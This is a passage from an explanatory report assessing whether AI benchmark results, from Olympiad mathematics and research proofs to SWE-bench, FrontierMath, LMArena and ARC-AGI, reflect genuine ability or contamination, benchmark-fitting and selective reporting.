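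Several of Tao's changes resemble what the companies did. DeepMind's 2024 systems had extra time and rewritten questions. In 2025, Deep Think's parallel lines of reasoning worked somewhat like a team that shares its progress, and DeepMind had given the model high-quality solutions and general tips on Olympiad problems. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed to the practice of submitting only the best solution. AI models often generate several answers and grade them to pick the strongest. This can raise a score considerably, and students who could do the same would probably score higher too. OpenAI did not say how many attempts its model had made.

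Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with each other, or with the human contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the testing method. He would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. Davis and Marcus read this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's result, though Tao said his remarks were not specific to any one result.

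His argument undermines the claim that these systems were as good as a student who scored 35. It does much less to undermine the claim that they produced correct proofs of five new and difficult problems, since most people could not do that under any of his altered rules unless they were told the answer. The withdrawn team raises the separate problem of unreported results, since a company that had tried the 2025 problems and done badly would have had no reason to announce it.

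### Reasons to doubt that the skill would carry over

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that contest results would lead directly to research progress. He recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an Olympiad gold medal and being unable to help any of the research mathematicians there. Riehl added that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. Olympiad problems are also guaranteed to have a short solution, while a researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true.

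Among people, success in mathematics contests correlates with later success. Huang and Yang counted 11 Olympiad gold medallists among the 34 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal since 1990. But Chollet's point about chess applies here too, since a company can train a model on far more contest mathematics than any teenager will see. The human correlation is therefore only weak evidence of what a model with the same score will do next.

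Davis and Marcus noted that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so they saw "little reason to take on faith" that the unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem. They wanted to know how the companies had trained the systems, what each problem had cost, and whether the improvement had made the models worse at anything else. They showed that evidence for transfer was missing in July 2025, but they gave no evidence that the techniques would fail on other problems.

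The developers replied that their methods were general. Wei wrote that OpenAI had reached this level through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute rather than a narrow method built for the task. Brown contrasted the model with earlier game-playing programs, which researchers had spent years developing to master a single domain. Thang Luong of DeepMind told Axios that the contest model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that the company already offered.

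Brown also gave a reason to expect the techniques to be useful elsewhere. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it instantly, which makes it easy to use as a reward in reinforcement learning. A proof runs to several pages and may take an expert hours to grade. If OpenAI had found a way to train models on work this hard to check, the method might suit many other tasks without a simple right answer. This is a better argument for general capability than the score itself, but OpenAI did not publish the method, so outsiders could not assess it.

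Both models also had special preparation in mathematics. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, and DeepMind had given its model extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving. Training a model on a lot of mathematics, even with a general method, may improve it mainly at mathematics.

### A near-replication in the open

Within days, Huang and Yang reported that they had solved the same five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that had averaged 13 points in MathArena's test. They published their prompts and code.

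1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its own draft. The first attempt nearly always exhausts the 32,768 tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro may spend on reasoning, so this step in effect gives it a second allowance.
3. The same model, now with a marker's instructions, goes through the proof and lists its faults. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification.
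4. The model may then go over the list and strike out mistaken complaints.
5. It corrects the proof and returns to the third step.

The program accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults persist. Huang and Yang reran the whole procedure until the program accepted a solution.

Huang and Yang first gave the model hints, suggesting mathematical induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Davis and Marcus thought the hints made the result less clear-cut than the companies' results, but they were delighted by the work's openness. The model still had to produce nearly all of each proof, but choosing a method is part of what the contest tests. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and solved both problems using more computation. By October 2025 they had also solved the five problems without hints using xAI's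 Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

No Olympiad coordinator marked these proofs, so the claim of five correct solutions depends on the judgement of Huang and Yang and of anyone who reads the proofs in their appendix. They report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 points, although five perfect solutions would give 35 points, or 83.3%. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini tried to prove that an easy upper bound was the true answer, but its argument relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

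MathArena provided firmer support by independently running the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, equivalent to 92nd place among 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the procedure, equivalent to third.

The replication partly answers Davis and Marcus, because it shows that a company needed no secret technique to reach this level on the first five problems. A public model already had most of the ability, and it reached this level with a published routine of drafting and checking. The replication also supports Tao's warning, because the same model could fall short of bronze or reach about the gold cut-off on the same six problems, depending on how people ran it.

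### Full marks in 2026

The next Olympiad took place in Shanghai in July 2026, with a record 666 contestants in 117 teams (Mathematical Association of America, 2026). Seven contestants scored a perfect 42. Two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had also scored 42 (*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, The Straits Times, 2026).

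Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to return solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers had graded the solutions. The Straits Times cites only the companies' own statements for both perfect scores and reports no IMO confirmation like the one Dolinar gave DeepMind in 2025. However, Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper article, states that the organisers officially marked both entries.

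The evidence for four more perfect scores is much weaker. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, so Claude was used to grade Anthropic's own entry as well as its rivals'. An automated grader may also miss a subtle gap that a coordinator would catch. At most the two Chinese entries' results could be called official, although Das wrote that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

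Even if only those two scores are valid, the failure on problem 6 in 2025 did not reflect a lasting limit. It is harder to say how much the systems improved, because the scores of 42 and 35 come from different years with different problems.

### The record in research mathematics

Davis and Marcus wrote in July 2025 that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. OpenAI first tried to add another in October 2025, when some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. They met a backlash, and Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, deleted his post about the breakthroughs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

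The First Proof challenge then offered a more orderly test, with ten research-level problems set by experts in their fields. At least two had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Such review is harder to arrange for research than for the Olympiad, which has coordinators and agreed criteria for every answer, because a proof in a specialised field may have only a handful of qualified readers.

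In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about 80 years earlier. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows as a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described it as the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people had done it alone.

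OpenAI said it used a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or targeted at this problem, and that it tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. If that is accurate, the result is strong evidence against the view that such models can solve only problems with a known short solution.

In July 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture holds that any graph (a network of points joined by edges) has a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice, provided the graph has no bridge, an edge whose removal would disconnect part of it. In a cube, for example, each edge lies between two faces, so the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice. Face outlines also work for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, as OpenAI's *A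 Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* notes in its review of earlier work, so the difficulty lay in graphs that can't be drawn that way.

OpenAI credited the proof to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which ran 64 agents in parallel and finished in under an hour. People supplied a long prompt, which OpenAI released as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes the instructions. The model was to assume that a complete proof existed, and it could not search the internet to check whether the problem was still open. Most agents worked without knowing which approach looked most promising, so that they would try different ones, while others tried to refute each candidate proof using a list of typical errors. The prompt also required the model to work for at least eight hours before giving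 up.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called it "a very nice proof", short and elementary enough that someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that people had tried the natural approach and moved on when it failed, whereas the model kept trying small variations. He also criticised the paper for omitting a 1983 article by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger that contained the main ideas. When The Decoder reported this, Bloom's was the most detailed public assessment and the wider mathematical community had not yet fully verified the proof, so it was less certain than the unit distance result.

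The mathematician Noga Alon was impressed that such a well-known conjecture had such a short proof. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it, and he expected models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Patience with such problems is an advantage in research, but it is different from inventing a new theory. Bloom said that neither this proof nor the unit distance result had needed a new theory.

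These results contradicted the expectation that the skill models showed in July 2025 would stay within contests. They do not show that the contest models could have done research, because OpenAI used later models and has not said how much those models build on the earlier one. They are also weak evidence about work outside mathematics, because the skill transferred only from one kind of mathematics to another. Bloom noted that AI companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes, much like the team leader in Tao's last example. The two solved conjectures show that the models can sometimes do research mathematics, but estimating how often would require knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

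## Had the models seen the questions or the answers?

A model cannot have memorised the proof of an open conjecture, and an Olympiad problem is new on the day of the contest. But most benchmarks keep the same questions for years, while AI companies keep collecting training data from the internet, where the questions and often the answers are available. Contamination is therefore the most common objection to a high score, and one of the few whose possible effect on the score can be worked out.

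### How much a leak can add

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of a benchmark's items and solves the rest at a rate p. Its score s is then

s = c + (1 − c)p, which gives p = (s − c)/(1 − c).

If a model scores 80% and has memorised 30% of the items, it could have solved about 71% (0.5/0.7) unaided. The leak added only nine points because the model would have solved most of the memorised items anyway. The same leak helps a weak model more, raising a score of 20% to 44%. A leak can also reverse a ranking, since a model that scores 75% without having seen any of the items is better than the one that scored 80%.

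By this formula, a leak would have to cover three quarters of the benchmark to raise a model's score from a true rate of 20% to 80% on its own. The formula assumes that the model recalls memorised answers perfectly and that the leaked items are as hard as the others. The main difficulty is that outsiders rarely know c, the share of the benchmark that leaked.

### How test material reaches a model

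In exact leakage, the training data contain a question and its answer word for word, perhaps because someone copied the benchmark's files to a website. Benchmark designers can put the files behind a password or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove documents that contain it. Neither measure helps once somebody has posted a copy without the string.

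Paraphrased leakage repeats the same content in different words, as in a translation or a forum discussion of the solution. It is harder to filter out and to define, because at some point a paraphrase of the answer becomes ordinary knowledge of the subject.

A developer may also have the test material. It can train on the questions, as OpenAI did with ARC's public training puzzles. Even without doing so, it can try several versions of a model on the questions and release the one that scores highest, or it can write similar practice problems. A search of the training data for copied questions would miss both practices.

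### Ways of detecting a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for text overlap, meaning any run of, say, 13 words that also occurs in a test question. A search for the question "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many is that in all?" would find an exact copy but miss the paraphrase "A bakery's afternoon sales were double the 14 loaves it sold before noon". It would also flag harmless matches, such as a stock instruction that appears in thousands of documents. Outsiders can seldom run this search because companies rarely publish their training data.

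Anyone can check for memorised answers by changing the names, numbers or wording of known questions and seeing whether the score falls. A model that has merely memorised the answer to the baker question will tend to say 42 even when the morning's sales change to 15. But a fall has other possible causes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites several studies in which paraphrases or new names shifted scores drastically, and treats this as a problem even when nothing has leaked. On the paired logic problems described earlier, for example, GPT-5 was much less consistent when the chains were very long, which points to trouble with length rather than memorised answers. A steady score doesn't rule out a leak, because a model that learned the method from a leaked solution can apply it to new numbers.

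Exact leakage is impossible when the questions were written after a model's training ended, as with MathArena's results on the 2025 university contest. New questions can still resemble old ones, as some 2025 AIME questions did. Testers also have to trust the company's word on when training ended, and the next generation of models can train on the questions, so they can't be reused as new ones.

The remaining method is to compare scores on public and private questions. With six samples per task, o3-preview scored 82.8% on ARC's public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. If memorised answers caused the whole gap, and the model solved the other public tasks at the semi-private rate, it had memorised the answers to about 29% of the public tasks. The scores with 1,024 samples give a similar estimate of 32%. But the same scores could occur without a leak if about 30% of the public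 puzzles were very easy, and ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty.

### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers built the programming benchmark SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a bug report or request that the project's programmers had already dealt with. The model receives the report and the code from before the programmers' change, and has to edit the code to resolve the report. Hidden tests check that the edit works and that nothing else has broken. The programmers' own change, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

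OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. AI companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major release. But the projects and their gold patches were public, and AI companies commonly train models on open-source code.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, this is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark.

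In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of a particular solution. One problem involved a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the description, so a correct fix that used a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

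A model that solves such a problem may have seen the gold patch, since it would otherwise have little chance of guessing the required name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

One of the 31 came from Django, a framework for building websites, and required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model seems to have learned this from the project's release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. A human expert might know it too, and would be right to use it at work, but the pass is weak evidence that the model can work out a solution for itself.

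OpenAI could not search its competitors' training data for overlap, so it tried to get their models to recite the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each problem's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit the same details from the model being tested. A third model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a problem's identifying number and produced details of the description and the exact corrected pattern for validating usernames. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one description and reproduced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the fragment had not mentioned.

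These recitations are strong evidence that models from all three companies had seen at least some of the material. They do not show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI published no count of the memorised problems. Failing to recite a solution would not show that a model had never seen it, since training on a solution can help a model that cannot repeat it. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure is plausible for the last few points, where the unfair problems were concentrated. It is much less plausible for the earlier rise, because exposure could explain that rise only if models had memorised a large part of the benchmark.

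### SWE-bench Pro and the problem of lax tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's recitation test had found fewer and milder signs of contamination on it, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. In July 2026 the company withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

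The 30% of tasks counted as broken included some with lax tests, which cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. A model may pass these without having seen the questions or answers, so a score above 70% isn't proof of memorisation. No honest score could exceed 70% if every broken task were impossible to pass honestly, but these tasks are not. A pass on a broken task suggests memorisation when the test demands an unguessable detail, and a marking error when the test hardly checks the work.

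The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the score lax tests could explain. The model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 144. The human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if all its failures were on broken ones. The reviewers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with some other main fault. A separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them with lax tests, and the same calculation gives at least 26 such passes.

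Memorisation could explain those remaining passes, but a model may also have inferred unstated requirements from conventions in the surrounding code, and reviewers may sometimes have called a task broken when a strong programmer could solve it. OpenAI did not report tracing individual passes to memorised patches.

The broken tasks cannot explain the rise in scores, because they were just as broken eight months earlier. Even if the later model passed all 249 of them, it must also have passed 338 of the other 482 tasks, or 70%. The earlier model's score corresponds to 170 passes, so it passed at most 35% of the sound tasks. Even on these assumptions, the pass rate on sound tasks about doubled. Some of that improvement may come from training on the projects' public code.

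### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath seemed much safer from leaks because Epoch AI had commissioned mathematicians to write new problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of them, most people assumed the company had never seen the problems.

OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding in a revision of its FrontierMath paper on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. The extent of OpenAI's access became widely known only in January 2025, and some mathematicians who had contributed problems said nobody had told them. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and explained that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. It also said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems.

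Epoch's safeguard was a hold-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised the solutions OpenAI did have should do clearly worse on these 50. But Epoch was still completing the set in January, so the set had not been used to check the December score.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3 and measured about 10%. As with ARC, this was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, and it had less computation to work with. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290, both before Epoch corrected faulty problems. OpenAI's December results had included a second, lower figure for o3, close to Epoch's measurement. Many people nevertheless took the difference between Epoch's score and OpenAI's first score as a sign that the first had been inflated.

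The lower score limits how much the released model could have memorised. If it reliably answered every problem whose solution it had seen, a score of 10% means it had memorised at most 10% of the solutions. This does not rule out memorisation by the December model, which outsiders could not test. The dispute is a good reason to discount OpenAI's own figure, but it is not evidence that the company broke its promise.

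### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

By 2026, independent testers were relying more on private questions. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, a weighted average that AI companies often cite. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with held-out questions or answers to 40% to make the index harder to game. Version 5, released on 27 October, was the first to put most of its weight on private material. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the share at 60%.

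Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, fell further behind. The strongest of them trailed the leader by three points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models with available weights scored 32. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65.

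IT之家 concluded that the new version had removed gains developers had made by optimising for public questions. If so, the gap should have opened mainly on the private tests. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* makes this hard to believe. Private material already carried about 45% of the weight in version 4.3, and version 5 added only about 15 percentage points, all from one new test, FrontierCode 2.0, in which models modify open-source software. The other two new tests, HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions) and Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work on a computer's command line), are public and together carry 25% of the weight.

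The widest gaps that IT之家 reported were on those two public tests. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, which accounts for about three of the 12 points between them overall. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. On the private FrontierCode, by contrast, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, although Opus 5.5 led.

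Open-weight models had also trailed on the hardest tests before the change. In April 2026, when the gap on the whole index was six points, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the best three scored 4% to 12% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. In July, The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 had solved about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached nearly 90%. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath cannot explain Anthropic's lead there. An index that replaces easier tests with harder ones will show a wider gap even if no model's training data contained any of the questions.

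New tests can also lower the scores of closed models. When version 4.0 replaced three older benchmarks in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. A drop between versions is therefore not a sign of earlier contamination by itself.

Leakage may still have contributed to the wider gap. A public test is nearly as good as a private one while it is new, and Terminal-Bench-Science was only at version 0.1, so models may have had little chance to train on it. Private questions are also less private when the model is closed, because they have to be sent to servers its developer controls, whereas a tester can run an open-weight model without its developer seeing them. A fairer comparison would give open and closed models matched public and private questions from the same benchmark and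 check which group's scores dropped more on the private ones. Harder tests explain the gap better than leaked answers do, on the evidence from version 5.

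## Were the models fitted to the kind of test?

A student who has worked through every past paper for an exam may score higher than their grasp of the subject deserves, even if every question is new, because they know which methods the examiners favour and what an answer should look like. A language model can have the same advantage, even on private questions, if its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones or picked it from many candidates because it did well on that kind of test. A tester can look for such benchmark-fitting by changing the form of the questions but not the ability they require.

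### Practice tasks and Goodhart's law

One way to fit a model to a benchmark is to train it on synthetic practice tasks. Chollet wrote ARC's puzzles by hand, but researchers have since written programs that generate puzzles like the published ones. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several. RE-ARC produces new examples of all 400 original training tasks, and BARC uses language models to invent new tasks based on descriptions of about 40% of the originals.

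A developer can also build reinforcement learning environments that resemble a benchmark's tasks. Grid puzzles suit this well because a computer can check an answer instantly, but the approach also works for games and programming projects. Outsiders usually cannot tell which environments a company has used.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control, which is usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone trains for a benchmark, having the ability is the main way to score well, so scores and ability go together. Once publicity and sales depend on the score, developers look for any way to raise it, including methods that don't improve the ability. But Goodhart's law doesn't show how much of a particular gain reflects improved ability. Practice on a wide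 enough range of puzzles may improve a model's reasoning as well as its score.

### Choosing among variants

A developer can also raise a score without further training by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed answer key to leak.

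When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement credited an LMArena rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Days later, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and answers. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

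heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the results did not apply to the version anyone could download. That version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

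Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the month before the release. LMArena let a few companies test privately and publish only the result they preferred. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they did not show that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it scored highest.

They did show why the practice inflates ratings. Each variant's measured rating β̂ₖ includes some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes. Picking the highest of N ratings favours the lucky ones, so

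E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever N is at least 2 and the ratings vary at all. Singh and colleagues checked this by entering two identical copies of a model made by the company Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the site, as they acknowledge.

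The two copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average rate about 20 points too high. This estimate is safer to use than the paper's simulation, because the paper reports inconsistent results for it, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

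Real variants also differ in how well they suit the test. Suppose their scores vary partly because of general ability, with variance a, and partly because of luck and a good fit to this one test, with variance f. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, a variant that scores d points above the average is expected to be only

d × a / (a + f)

points better in ability. If f is three times a, a lead of 40 points corresponds to ten points of ability. The lucky part should fade as more people vote, but an answering style that voters like will keep its advantage.

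Training can produce the same kind of advantage. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of training data from Chatbot Arena went from zero to 70%, while other tasks showed limited benefits, as we would expect if the model was being fitted to the benchmark.

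Choosing the best-scoring of several models inflates the score less on a test with right and wrong answers, where style doesn't count. On 100 ARC puzzles, chance typically shifts a score of about 75% by roughly four points, so the best of 27 equally good models would score eight or nine points too high. That could change which model ranks first, but it could not explain the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%.

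### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles on the same kind of grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that the average task involves 2.7 transformation steps, up from 1.3 in the first version. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 300 seconds per task, up from 30. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public, although the average person solved only 60% of them.

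In May 2025 AI systems scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% on the private tasks with the help of large amounts of synthetic training data. Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with added software that made it check and revise its answers. OpenAI's own table from September 2026 gives 95.0%.

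*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared systems tested on both versions. Individual commercial models scored 40% to 63% lower on the second, and competition winners scored 70% to 77% lower. The survey attributed the drops to fundamental limits in combining several steps rather than to overfitting, because organisers had verified the scores on held-out tasks. If OpenAI's figure is right, the limits were not fundamental. Also, held-out tasks rule out memorised answers, but not practice on puzzles of the same type.

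ARC Prize came to think that such practice was affecting the scores. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can now overfit even to private tasks if they are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on enough public material. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends each puzzle as rows of whole numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colours for these numbers when it shows puzzles to people. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had raised the score.

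Knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle, but a model that recognises ARC from bare numbers may also have learned which kinds of rule ARC's designers like. An experiment on GPT-5.2 gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with the numbers helps. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit in the public puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and changed nothing else.

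| GPT-5.2, two runs | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The model lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1, less than a fifth of its score, and between a quarter and two fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the drop may instead come from strings of punctuation being harder for a language model to keep track of. But the swap removes only the benefit of knowing the digits, so any benefit from having practised ARC's typical rules remains in both columns.

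That second benefit can be large on ARC-AGI-1, the easier version. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and no general pretraining. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, but it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, so a score at that level is possible without general capability. It scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

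Familiarity with the format cannot explain the whole rise on ARC-AGI-2 either. In spring 2025, the released o3 could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, but scores on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, were still about 3%. Each task has its own rule, so targeted training could explain the later rise only if it covered puzzles with several steps and carried over to rules the model had not practised. A model that can apply its training to new rules has some of the ability that Chollet wanted to measure. Chollet and colleagues agree, crediting reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" on tasks fairly close to what they already know. The scores do not show whether this ability extends beyond grid puzzles, and ARC Prize abandoned the static format for ARC-AGI-3.

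### The rules behind the answers

To find out whether o3 used the intended abstractions, Mitchell and her colleagues turned to ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 items.

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with one attempt per item. They asked for a rule in words as well as the finished grid, and compared the models with people's answers from a 2023 study of ConceptARC. Working from text at medium effort, o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1% of items, Gemini for 66.0% and Claude for 60.2%. People, who saw pictures, got 73.0% right.

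The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules used the concept the designer had in mind. Unintended rules fitted all the demonstrations but relied on something else, and wrong rules did not fit the demonstrations. In one task, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude produced that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration by coincidence but produced the wrong grid on the test.

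In another task the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there was just one. This time the unintended rule gave the correct grid, so it would count as a full success under ordinary scoring.

The table shows the kinds of rule that accompanied correct grids. "Python" means that the model could write and run code.

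| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, text and Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text and Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text and Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, pictures | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

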